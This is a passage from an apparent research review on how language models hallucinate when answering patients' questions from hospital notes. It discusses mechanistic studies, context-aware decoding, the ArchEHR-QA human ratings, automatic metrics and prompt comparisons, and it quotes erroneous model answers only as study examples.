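Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for traces of this competition inside Llama-2-7B-chat. They used a collection of answers based on supplied documents, in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations, and they calculated two scores:

- The external context score belongs to an attention head. It takes the tenth of the document's tokens to which the head gives most weight, and measures how similar their hidden states are to the hidden state of the word in the answer.
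- The parametric knowledge score belongs to a feed-forward block. It measures how much the block changes the probabilities of the next word. To read off probabilities partway through the network, the team used a technique called the logit lens, which treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in faithful answers than in hallucinated ones. The feed-forward blocks of the later layers changed the probabilities more in hallucinated answers. Hallucination was therefore associated with weaker use of the document and a larger contribution from stored knowledge. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads, which reproduce earlier tokens, though the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right part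 of the document and that the model lost the information later, while generating the answer.

The team also added noise to the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Either change made faithful answers less probable than the same change elsewhere in the network did. This is good evidence that these components matter for a faithful answer, but weaker evidence that they caused the hallucinations that occurred without any interference. A combination of the two scores ranked a hallucinated answer above a faithful one in about 75% of random pairs for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and in 82% for Llama-2-13B. Chance would give 50%, so the scores help identify hallucinations but still rank many pairs wrongly.

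Other studies have found a similar split between components that draw on the supplied text and components that draw on memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Jin and colleagues, who switched off selected attention heads to make a model rely more on the supplied text or more on memory. It also describes an experiment in which Minder and colleagues trained models to choose between the two sources and found that a single direction in one layer's hidden states controlled the choice. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) examines models that process images, where a few heads in the upper layers favour the image and feed-forward blocks reinforce stored knowledge.

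A model may not have fixed parts for using the note and for using memory. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attention heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory could switch roles when the conflict between the two sources changed slightly. In their logit-lens analysis, the preference for one answer over the other became clear only in the second half of the network, which is consistent with the findings on late feed-forward blocks in *ReDeEP*. But *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) warns that the logit lens may misrepresent what the network computes, especially in early layers. None of this work used hospital notes.

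### Context-aware decoding

A method from 2023 makes the two influences visible in a formula. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which strengthens the effect of the supplied text without further training. For every word, the program runs the model once with the note and once without it, and combines the results:

p_new(y) ∝ p(y | D, x) · [p(y | D, x) / p(y | x)]^a

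Here D is the note, x is the question plus the answer so far, and y is a possible next word. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The term p(y | x) is the word's probability without the note, which comes from stored knowledge. The fraction in brackets measures the note's influence and is above 1 if the note makes the word more likely and below 1 if less likely. With a = 0 the formula gives the model's ordinary output, and with a = 1 it counts the note's influence twice.

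Suppose a note records that a patient went home on clopidogrel after a stroke, and the model has so far written "After your stroke, the doctors prescribed". For simplicity, this example allows only two possible next words, and all its numbers are invented.

| Next word | Without the note | With the note | Influence of the note | New probability (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clopidogrel (in the note) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.80 |
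| aspirin (not in the note) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The note makes "clopidogrel" four times as likely, but "aspirin" is still more likely because the model's stored association between stroke and aspirin is so strong. With a = 1, the formula gives 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 for clopidogrel and 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.4 for aspirin, which rescale to 0.80 and 0.20. The program would still write the wrong drug in one answer out of five. A note-only instruction changes the probabilities in the "with the note" column. It might raise clopidogrel from 0.40 to 0.70, which would leave aspirin at 0.30.

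If the note doesn't name the drug, the probabilities with and without the note are about the same. The fraction is then close to 1, and the probability of aspirin stays near 0.90 whatever the value of a. Shi and colleagues mention this property in a footnote, but it is a serious limitation for hospital notes. The method does little when the note lacks the relevant information, although it helps when the note contradicts the model's expectations.

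Context-aware decoding raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early model without instruction training, from 9.6% to 37.7% on passages with swapped names. FLAN-T5 11B, which had instruction training, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1% on these passages, and its accuracy on unaltered passages fell by three points.

Later methods are designed to avoid that loss. AdaCAD adjusts the strength at every word, and others change what the program compares the full prompt with. Lee and colleagues tested several of them and their own method, factorized contrastive decoding. The table gives the change in average score, in points, compared with ordinary sampling.

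| Method | Full prompt compared with | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Question without the passage | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | The same, with varying strength | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Random-passage decoding | Another question's passage | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Instructive Decoding | The opposite instruction | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | Another passage and, separately, the opposite instruction | +7.2 | +0.8 |

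Context-aware decoding makes answers worse on ordinary passages because it favours words that would be unlikely without the passage. When asked who plays a character named Zooey Rice, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the actress under ordinary sampling but answered "Zooey Rice" under context-aware decoding. Hospital notes mostly record usual treatments, so the correct word is often likely even without the note, and the method does little to favour it.

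The newer method also did slightly better on passages without an answer, where the prompt asked for the reply "unknown". It gave that reply 50% of the time, up from 44%, so half its answers were still wrong.

These methods need the model's probabilities, which a hospital can access when it runs the model itself. They also take more computation. Context-aware decoding doubles it, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), and factorized contrastive decoding took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. Lee and colleagues tested only short answers and list longer ones as future work, so the gains may not extend to a 75-word reply to a patient.

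### Why a model may depart from the note

Of the possible causes, a strong association learned in training has the best experimental support. In one of Jeripity Venkata's tests, the model first answered from memory and then received a document that contradicted its answer. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the document's answer for 85% of obscure facts but only 54% of well-known ones. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models gave memorised answers more often for frequently mentioned countries, though Qwen3-32B, the largest, did not. With the explicit "ONLY" instruction, the gap between obscure and well-known facts in Jeripity Venkata's tests disappeared because the models nearly always complied.

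These experiments tested facts about films, books and capitals, not medical facts. The word "cirrhosis" could plausibly lead a model to add the disease's usual complications in the same way. Jonker and colleagues found two unsupported complications in one answer, which fits this explanation.

The evidence on the effect of a long note is mixed. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted text between the false statement and the question. A paragraph of about 128 tokens on plant cells raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in one older model, Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral-3 models. With sentences about the capitals of other countries, the share fell in nearly all Pythia sizes as the text grew longer. A discharge summary is probably more like these sentences than the plant cell paragraph, since it lists many similar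 drugs, dates and test results. But the Pythia models were not trained to follow instructions, and the longest inserted text had 1,024 tokens, fewer than most of the Lausanne letters.

The evidence on giving a model many rules at once is indirect. Jonker and colleagues saw rules interfere with one another when models rewrote patients' questions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that training Vicuna-7B to keep to supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its score for following instructions by 37.9%. The two abilities can evidently compete during training, but this experiment does not show whether adding rules to a prompt weakens the ones already there.

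**Prohibitions that name what they forbid** might backfire, because a ban on mentioning complications, for example, puts the word "complications" in the prompt. This is conjecture, and two results count against a strong version of it. Jeripity Venkata's prompt explicitly banned the use of prior knowledge, and the models complied almost perfectly. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, telling models to ignore the passage made them rely on it less, even though the instruction mentioned it. A prompt that lists particular diseases to avoid may be riskier than the Munich prompt, which names only broad categories such as outside medical knowledge.

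Another conjecture is that compressing an answer into 75 words leads a model to add links, such as "because" or "after", that the note doesn't state. The conflict experiments can't show this because their answers are only a few words long. To test it directly, researchers could ask the same model the same questions under several word limits and count the unsupported links per claim.

### What is known about small models

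A small model stores fewer facts, so it has less outside knowledge to add. Across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, larger models tended to give memorised answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.53). The Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any tested book's author, even without a conflicting statement. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most model families, larger models more often gave the correct answer when the passage lacked it. In the test by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B scored 62.6 on altered passages and Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.4.

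A small model can still be unreliable, even though it has less to add from memory. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models that Zhang and colleagues tested, answered 48% of the questions it should have declined. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models passages with a planted false claim. Of 2,350 answers, 60% repeated the claim, 4% gave the correct answer from memory and 36% gave some other wrong answer. This last group is the bigger worry for a hospital because those answers match neither the passage nor the truth, while the answers that repeated the claim are at least grounded in the passage.

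*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6% of questions that it could not answer alone, even when given passages containing the answer, or about 21% if wordier answers are accepted. But Pandey chose the passages by searching for the answer's text, and a passage can contain "1960" without saying what happened that year. Refusals make up 24% of the model's failures, and some of them may therefore have been correct. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 82 out of 100 on ordinary reading-comprehension passages in the test by Lee and colleagues. The scoring differs, but a gap this large suggests that many of Pandey's passages did not answer the question.

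Models of similar size also differ widely. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 49% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen3-8B 18% and Olmo-3-7B 12%, though Olmo also refused 48% of the answerable ones. Switching on Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning mode raised the share of unanswerable questions it answered from 18% to 41%.

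## What human judges found in 2,800 answers

Experiments with altered facts about films and capitals can measure how strongly a model relies on memory, but not how often its replies to patients go wrong. Soni and Demner-Fushman collected the largest set of human judgments on that question by having medical students rate 2,800 answers from the 2025 ArchEHR-QA task. They released the study in October 2025 and published the journal version in May 2026. Soni and colleagues had called human evaluation the gold standard in their overview of the competition, but the time between the submission deadline and publication was too short for it.

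### How the students rated the answers

Twenty-eight systems answered the same 100 test questions. Twenty-four of the systems were competition entries, and the other four were baselines that Soni and Demner-Fushman built from Llama 4 and Mixtral 8x22B. Every answer had fewer than 75 words and cited sentences from the note.

Three students from a pool of 26 judged each answer. A physician first reviewed each student's ratings of five answers and corrected obvious mistakes, but let genuine differences of opinion stand. After that the students worked alone and never discussed a case. They had three questions to settle:

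- Does the output answer the question? The labels are "yes", "partially" and "no".
- Does it use the evidence in the note? "Yes" requires at least one claim that the note supports or from which a reader could infer it. "Refutes" requires at least one claim that the note refutes, and "no" means that no claim uses the note.
- Does it use general knowledge? "Yes" covers knowledge that is in line with the question or neutral to it. "Conflicting" covers contradictory or incorrect knowledge, "including hallucinations".

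This gave 8,400 judgments per question. Soni and Demner-Fushman report them individually, by majority vote, and after reconciliation with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). This statistical model estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement and infers the most probable label for each answer. Ratings from students with higher estimated reliability count for more, so one student can outvote two others.

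| Question | Label | Single judgments | Majority | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | Yes | 45.5% | 45.9% | 45.6% |
| | Partially | 31.4% | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| | No | 23.1% | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Uses the evidence | Yes | 82.6% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| | No | 10.0% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| | Refutes | 7.3% | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| Uses general knowledge | Yes | 27.3% | 20.8% | 33.9% |
| | No | 68.9% | 74.5% | 58.1% |
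| | Conflicting | 3.8% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The majority figures add up to less than 100% because the three students sometimes chose three different labels.

The most common failure was not answering the question. Fewer than half the answers fully addressed it, and between 21% and 27% did not address it at all. Claims that the note refutes were rarer, though their share is almost four times as high when counted by MACE as by majority.

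The published counts explain most of this gap. Students chose "refutes" 615 times, and at least two of them agreed on it for 101 answers. At least one student therefore chose "refutes" for between 413 and 514 answers, or 15% to 18% of the total. A second student agreed on only about a fifth to a quarter of these. MACE labels 393 answers as refuted, and for at least 292 of them, no more than one student had chosen that label.

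It is unclear which figure is closer to the truth. When only one student reports a contradiction, that student may be the only one who read the note closely, or may have misread it. MACE uses only the ratings and can't check them against the note. The training material may also have inflated the count, because its worked example about viral meningitis applies the "refutes" label too strictly. For these systems, a fair estimate is that 4% to 14% of answers contain a refuted claim.

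### How far the students agreed

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree if students had assigned the labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the use of evidence, 76.5% of pairs agreed, but 82.6% of all ratings were "yes", so random ratings would have agreed about 69.8% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.765 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or 0.22. It was 0.35 for answering the question and 0.16 for general knowledge.

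Soni and Demner-Fushman point out that kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, and that other studies of open-ended medical text report similar values. Both points are fair, but for anyone interested in hallucinations, the rare labels are the ones that matter. The high raw agreement on evidence comes mostly from students agreeing that an answer used the note somewhere.

Agreement on whether an answer addressed the question rises considerably, to a kappa of 0.55, when "partially" counts as "yes". The students disagreed mainly about how fully an answer addressed it. Combining "refutes" with "no" on the evidence question barely improves agreement (kappa 0.24).

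Rankings of whole systems are much steadier than judgments of single answers, because individual disagreements partly cancel out over 100 cases. Soni and Demner-Fushman got similar rankings whether they added up the students' scores or used MACE. When systems were ranked on how well they answered the question, one rating per answer gave almost the same order. The study is therefore good evidence of which systems did better, but weaker evidence of how often answers contain an error.

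### The antibiotics question and four answers to it

The 88-year-old woman whose relative asked about her antibiotics had gone to hospital after hitting her head. Two of the eight sentences in the note excerpt are essential. Sentence 5 covers the low oxygen levels, the chest X-ray and the pneumonia, and sentence 6 covers the intravenous antibiotics that staff started "for this right away" and her improvement.

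The clinician's version of the question is why she received the antibiotics. The note gives the reason, but not whether they were necessary. In the reference answer, the clinician concludes that they were, which is a reasonable inference from her pneumonia but goes beyond the note.

Soni and Demner-Fushman print three sample answers. The one that students rated worst on answering the question says the patient got antibiotics "because there is no information available regarding the necessity of these medications". It cites sentence 1, which is only the heading "Discharge Instructions". Part of this is defensible, since the note doesn't cover whether she needed them, but missing information can't be the reason she got them, and the answer never mentions pneumonia.

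The answer with the worst ratings on evidence and knowledge calls the antibiotics "a precautionary measure to prevent potential infections following the head injury". It cites sentence 6 but not sentence 5, which is needed to tell what "for this" in sentence 6 refers to. Most of the systems selected the relevant sentences before writing the answer, so this one may have left out sentence 5 and then filled the gap with a plausible reason for the antibiotics. This explanation is conjecture, because the study does not describe how this particular system worked.

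The answer that students rated best on all three questions gives the right reason but adds the unsupported claim about complications of untreated pneumonia. The study lists the answer's use of general medical knowledge among its merits.

In the fourth answer, which comes from the dataset paper by Soni and Demner-Fushman, Llama 4 wrote that the X-ray had indicated low oxygen levels. The table gives each answer's citation F1, calculated from the sentences it cites.

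| Answer | Sentences cited | Citation F1 | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No information available" | 1 | 0 | Leaves out the pneumonia |
| Precaution after a head injury | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.33 | Gives an invented reason |
| Rated best by students | 5, 6 | 1 | Adds an unsupported claim about complications |
| Llama 4 | 5, 6 | 1 | Misstates what the X-ray showed |

The two answers that cite the right sentences both get a perfect citation F1 score, even though both contain a hallucination, because the metric compares only the sentence numbers and not the words beside them. A model can select the right evidence and then misreport it, as Llama 4 did here. Clinicians make citation errors too. In the study's printed version of this case, the clinician's answer cites sentence 6 for the X-ray result, which is in sentence 5.

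AlignScore did not detect the error either. Llama 4's answer, which contained a refuted claim, scored 56.0 out of 100 against the clinician's answer and 66.4 against the essential note sentences and the question. Llama 4's averages over the test cases with the same prompting method were lower, at 36.0 and 54.0.

### What the percentages leave out

An answer needs only one supported claim to get a "yes" for use of evidence, so the figure of 82.6% doesn't show whether the other claims in those answers were supported. An answer can also meet the definitions of both "yes" and "refutes", and the guidelines have no rule for that case. When Soni and Demner-Fushman reviewed Llama 4's antibiotics answer themselves, they recorded one supported claim and one refuted claim. The students had to choose a single label, and those who chose "yes" for mixed answers will have lowered the refuted share.

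No label covers claims that the note doesn't address. The nearest substitute is general knowledge, which appeared in 27.3% of judgments, or 31.1% with the conflicting kind included. The combined share is 41.9% by MACE. These figures suggest that outside knowledge was common, but an invented fact about the patient, such as a complication she never had, isn't general knowledge. A student might have labelled it "conflicting", because that definition mentions hallucinations, or let it pass if it sounded plausible. The total share of answers with an unsupported claim is therefore unknown.

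The scoring even rewards some of these claims. To rank the systems, Soni and Demner-Fushman gave one point for acceptable general knowledge, none for its absence and minus one for conflicting knowledge. An answer to the antibiotics question that used only the note would therefore score one point lower than the one with the extra claim about complications. That makes sense if the aim is a helpful reply, but it means the knowledge ranking partly conflicts with the note-only rule.

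Not all the systems worked under a note-only rule. According to *LIMICS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Remaki, Violle and colleagues, 2025), the organisers first told teams to avoid external knowledge, then relaxed this guideline. In the LIMICS team's best system, OpenAI's o4-mini first wrote a detailed answer without restrictions on format. A second model then picked the note sentences that supported the answer, rewrote it from those sentences alone and shortened it to 75 words. Outside knowledge could influence which sentences the system chose, but the later steps should have removed most of it from the text. The study doesn't compare systems with and without a note-only instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction helps.

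The percentages also combine results from 28 systems of very uneven quality, and the study does not report the refuted share for each. The systems differed most on the hardest cases, so the pooled figure is least informative there. Fourteen of the 24 competing teams used commercial models such as OpenAI's, which many hospitals could not use for patient data. All the systems date from the first half of 2025, and newer models may do better.

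The rule is strict again for 2026. Majeedi and colleagues say the answering task allows "only information from the notes". However, the published results for that year are automatic scores. Yurt and colleagues, whose Munich prompt is the clearest example of a note-only instruction, report six measures of similarity between their answers and the clinicians', but no count of unsupported claims.

### What the automatic scores measure

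Human rating on this scale is slow, and the main purpose of the 2,800-answer study was to find out which automatic scores could stand in for it when comparing systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the 28 systems by each score and compared the result with the students' ranking. They used Kendall's τ, which is calculated from pairs of systems:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite order, and n is the number of systems. With 28 systems there are 378 pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.56 means the two rankings agree on 78% of the pairs, and a τ of −0.40 means they agree on only 30%.

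Citation F1 also has a lenient version, which accepts supplementary sentences as correct citations. The other scores compare the answer's text with a reference text.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn every token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then looks for the best match for each token in the other text. If the answer's tokens are a₁ to aₘ and the reference's tokens are r₁ to rₙ, then:

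precision = (1/m) Σ_i max_j sim(a_i, r_j)

recall = (1/n) Σ_j max_i sim(a_i, r_j)

The score combines the two the same way citation F1 does. It averages over all tokens, so one wrong drug name or a missing "not" in a 75-word answer barely changes it.

SARI comes from research on text simplification. It scores the words and phrases a system kept, added or deleted relative to a source text by comparing them with a reference. AlignScore is the closest to a test of grounding, but what it tests depends on the reference text.

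Soni and Demner-Fushman tried two reference texts. One was the clinician's answer, and the other was the essential note sentences joined to the question. The choice made a large difference, as these selected results show. Each range covers the two ways of combining the students' ratings.

| Students' ranking on | Automatic score | Reference | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 |
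| Answering the question | AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Answering the question | SARI | Note sentences and question | −0.43 to −0.40 |
| Use of evidence | SARI | Note sentences and question | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Use of evidence | Citation F1 | Sentence labels | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| General knowledge | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| General knowledge | SARI | Note sentences and question | −0.45 to −0.18 |

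With the same reference, SARI's ranking agrees fairly well with the students' ranking on evidence but is the reverse of their ranking on answering the question. BERTScore's correlation with the students' ranking on answering the question also changed sign, from positive when the clinician's answer was the reference to negative when the note was.

The reason is probably what the students disliked. Soni and Demner-Fushman report that systems got low ratings for answering the question mainly because they rephrased the evidence without addressing what the patient had asked. Such an answer shares many words with the note, so it scores well when the note is the reference, but it shares far fewer with a clinician's answer, which selects the relevant facts and draws a conclusion.

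DMIS Lab's system was an extreme case in the competition. Soni and colleagues ranked it first of 24 for similarity to the note and question, with an AlignScore of 92.4, but last for similarity to the clinicians' answers, with an AlignScore of 9.2. Its overall place fell from first to nineteenth, though the organisers had also revised the sentence labels in the meantime. Its answers presumably stayed very close to the wording of the note. A hospital might prefer this system if it wanted strict grounding, but would reject it if it wanted readable replies.

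When judging general knowledge, the students gave credit for sound information from outside the note. The systems they ranked high on this criterion also tended to give answers similar to the clinicians'. This is consistent with the clinicians' own answers, which sometimes include outside knowledge, such as the statement that a patient with a ruptured aneurysm will die without immediate repair. A score that rewards similarity to these answers may therefore favour systems that go beyond the note.

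AlignScore doesn't properly test grounding with the note-based reference either. That reference leaves out the note's sentences labelled supplementary or not relevant, so a claim can look unsupported even when one of those sentences supports it. The reference also includes the patient's question, so a claim that merely repeats what the patient wrote can look supported.

BLEU, another score in the competition, counts the word sequences an answer shares with the reference and penalises answers that are shorter than the reference. Remaki and colleagues attribute all teams' low BLEU scores in the first round to this penalty, since the organisers compared 75-word answers with a much longer combination of questions and note sentences.

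Citation F1 predicted the students' ranking on evidence less well than SARI did. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest that this is because nearly all systems chose their citations in a separate step, so the score mostly reflects how well that step worked, not how the answer used the sentences. Within citation F1, recall followed the students' ranking better than precision did (0.32 to 0.39 against 0.11 to 0.16). This is unsurprising, because a single supported claim earns a "yes" and the rubric does not penalise irrelevant material.

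All these correlations concern whole systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman stress that automatic scores are less reliable for individual answers, and they do not propose replacing human evaluation where safety is at stake. BERTScore can help a hospital shortlist systems if clinicians have written reference answers, but it can't show whether a particular reply is safe to send.

### Errors reported in other studies

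No study has counted the types of hallucination in answers from hospital notes. Researchers chose the published examples, often because an answer had an unusually high or low score, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

**Wrong links between true facts.** Llama 4's sentence about the X-ray connects facts from the note incorrectly, as does its claim that surgeons repaired an aneurysm to save the patient's life after two cardiac arrests. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* reports a related problem, in which a system that combines several evidence sentences produces unsupported or loosely grounded paraphrases. The Yale team used some of the stronger commercial models of the time, including GPT-5.2, so this is not only a weakness of small models. The error can also occur when the facts come from a single sentence, as the low oxygen, the X-ray and the pneumonia do in the antibiotics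 note. A reviewer who only searches the note for the answer's key terms will find them all and may miss the mistake.

**Invented findings.** In an answer about cirrhosis, Jonker and colleagues found two unsupported complications, portal gastropathy (a change in the stomach lining caused by high pressure in the vein that leads to the liver) and Budd-Chiari syndrome (a blockage of the veins that drain the liver). Unlike a false link, such an error is easy to find by searching the note for the term. It could frighten the patient more, though, because it would read as a serious new diagnosis. Jonker and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering alone cannot eliminate the risk of hallucination.

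**Altered numbers and strength.** The best count of error types comes from a different task, answering questions from the European Society of Cardiology's treatment guidelines. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 606 instances that an automatic checker had flagged and confirmed 284 as hallucinations. Most of the others were mistakes by the checker. After repeated instances were grouped, 59 distinct hallucinations remained, of which 42% were wrong numerical thresholds, 24% were errors in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10% were invented attributions. In answers based on a hospital note, the comparable errors would be changing a dose or date, or dropping a "likely". Whether they are equally common there is an open question, since a discharge summary is much shorter and has fewer thresholds to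 confuse.

Some answers falsely claimed that information was missing. In the dataset paper by Soni and Demner-Fushman, a woman asked whether her husband was taking his tablets for tuberculous meningitis in the right order. Llama 4 replied that there was no specific order for the prescribed medications. But the note contained a schedule for the steroid dexamethasone, starting at 6 mg intravenously every six hours and falling gradually to an oral dose. The reviewers marked the answer as refuted.

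That verdict is correct for the clinician's version of the question, which asks about the prescribed medications in general, but the wife had asked about the tuberculosis tablets. The clinician's reference answer gives no order for those, so the note may not have contained one. If so, Llama 4's claim that information was missing would have been correct if it had referred only to the tablets.

The rest of the answer has a different fault, which is that it presents the wife's account of when her husband takes each drug as his current regimen. It also guesses that one large tablet is "likely Isoniazid". Its AlignScore was 1.5 against the clinician's answer and 56.3 against the essential note sentences and the question. The second score is presumably higher because it repeats so much of the question.

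**Answers to a different question.** Jonker and colleagues also describe a case in which the note dealt mainly with treatment for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. The model instead wrote about alcohol and Coumadin, a brand of the anticoagulant warfarin. Even if every statement in such an answer were medically correct, the patient would learn nothing about the treatment.

Omissions differ from hallucinations but can mislead in a similar way. One person asked about a patient's chances of survival after bowel surgery and septicaemia. Llama 4's answer sounded more optimistic than the record. It described a stable condition and continued improvement with rehabilitation, but left out the antibiotics the patient still needed and the care of her colostomy, a surgical opening for the bowel.

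Another answer kept to the note but left out one of the main treatments. A woman with liver disease had fluid around her lungs, and the clinician's version of the question was whether she was getting treatment for the swelling. Llama 4 named her two diuretics with the correct doses, and the reviewers found support in the note for what it included. It did not mention that doctors had already drained the fluid through a needle, or that she was due to see a liver specialist.

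## How prompt wording and model size change the result

A fairly simple experiment would show how much the note-only instruction helps. Using one model and a set of hospital notes with patients' questions, researchers would generate two answers to each question, one with the instruction in the prompt and one without it. Both prompts would set the same word limit. Reviewers who did not know which answer was which would check every claim against the note, count the unsupported and contradicted ones, and record whether each answer addressed the question. Repeating the experiment with a small and a mid-sized model would show whether the benefit depends on size.

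Nobody appears to have published this experiment for patients' questions about hospital notes. The ArchEHR-QA teams compared prompts and models, but mostly judged the answers by how closely they resembled the clinicians' answers. Lee and colleagues reversed the instruction while keeping the passage fixed, but not on medical text. A few studies did parts of the experiment on clinical text.

### Comparisons on clinical text

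*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a with-and-without comparison. The researchers wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or medical condition. They gave the cases to six models under three conditions: default settings, a mitigating prompt, and temperature 0. This produced 5,400 outputs, 300 for each model under each condition. They counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

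The mitigating prompt, which Medical Economics (2025) describes as a one-line caution, lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. With 300 outputs per figure, a 30-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes random sampling, made no significant difference.

A single line in the prompt can evidently change a model's output a good deal. But in these cases the supplied text contained the falsehood, so a claim that merely repeated it would be grounded, and a note-only instruction would allow it. The mitigating prompt had to make the models doubt their input, whereas a note-only instruction tells them to rely on it. The two prompts target the same error only where a model went on to explain the invented condition, since that explanation had no basis in the text. The cases were also designed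 to mislead the models, so the 44% doesn't indicate how they would perform on ordinary notes.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4, that produced clinical notes from the same 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of these as major, meaning that they could change the diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

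Every prompt printed in the article tells the model to include only what the transcript mentions, so the comparisons can show the effect of the surrounding wording but not of the rule itself. The table gives the counts for 25 notes per set-up.

| Set-up | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt, first version | 9, of which 4 major | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt, revised | 1 major | 10 | 74 |
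| Facts extracted before the note is written | 54, of which 25 major | 47 | 188 |
| Output in a fixed data format, first version | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Output in a fixed data format, last version | 3, of which 2 major | 0 | 54 |

The first structured prompt told the model that every decision was "life or death" and forbade it to link causes to conditions unless the physician had done so. The revised prompt dropped both. It added a more detailed template, the status "unknown" for missing information, and style rules such as keeping any quantities mentioned. Asgari and colleagues report that major hallucinations fell from four to one, a 75% reduction. This is very weak evidence that the revised prompt is better, because five hallucinations would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time if the two prompts were equally good.

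The drop in major omissions from 24 to 10 is harder to explain by chance. In the experiments with a fixed data format, major omissions disappeared, while hallucinations fell from four to three. So once the source-only rule was in place, rewording the rest of the prompt mainly changed how much the model left out. This matters for answers to patients too, although a 75-word limit forces omissions that would be unnecessary in a full clinical note.

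A similar rule worked much less well in text meant for patients. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 63 psychiatric notes in plain, empathetic language. Their prompt allowed only patient information that was "explicitly stated". Psychiatrists coded 20 of the rewritten notes and found 134 errors. The most common kind was speculation, with 55 instances in 19 of the notes. One original note recorded only that the patient's family doctor was going on holiday, and the model added that this might affect the patient's care.

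GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and the psychiatrists' agreement on what counted as an error fell just short of the usual threshold (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, against 0.67). The study didn't test a version without the rule, so the result doesn't show that the rule was useless. But the prompt's requests for empathy and easy reading probably conflicted with its requirement of strict fidelity. The rewritten notes had 39% more words on average than the originals. Some of those extra words explain abbreviations, but many must have come from outside the note.

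The error rates in the two studies look further apart than they are, because one counts sentences and the other counts notes. The 1.47% of sentences amounts to about 42 hallucinated sentences per 100 notes, compared with about 275 speculative additions per 100 psychiatric notes, which averaged only 122 words. The gap is still large, and the older model may explain part of it. So may the stricter psychiatrists, who objected to exaggerated emotion as well as invented facts. The task probably matters most, because condensing a long consultation leaves less room for invention than expanding a few terse phrases into friendly prose. Answering a patient involves some condensing and some expanding.

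*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. This range reflects differences in tasks and counting methods more than differences between models, so a hospital can't use any of the figures to predict its own system's rate. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a Taiwanese system whose developers banned new values and inferences in the prompt but still judged the risk of invented vital signs unacceptable.

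### Eleven prompts and many models

Jonker and colleagues made the broadest comparison of answer prompts in ArchEHR-QA 2026. Their eleven prompts scored similarly on the 20 development cases. The choice of model made more difference. Among the team's official entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash with two worked examples scored 35.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one example scored 33.9. The winning team scored 36.3, and the median was 32.9.

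The scores are poor evidence of how much prompt wording affects hallucination, because they measure similarity to a clinician's answer, and two invented complications in a 75-word answer barely change that similarity. The average score could look much the same whether the strict "clinical auditor" prompt halved the number of unsupported claims or had no effect.

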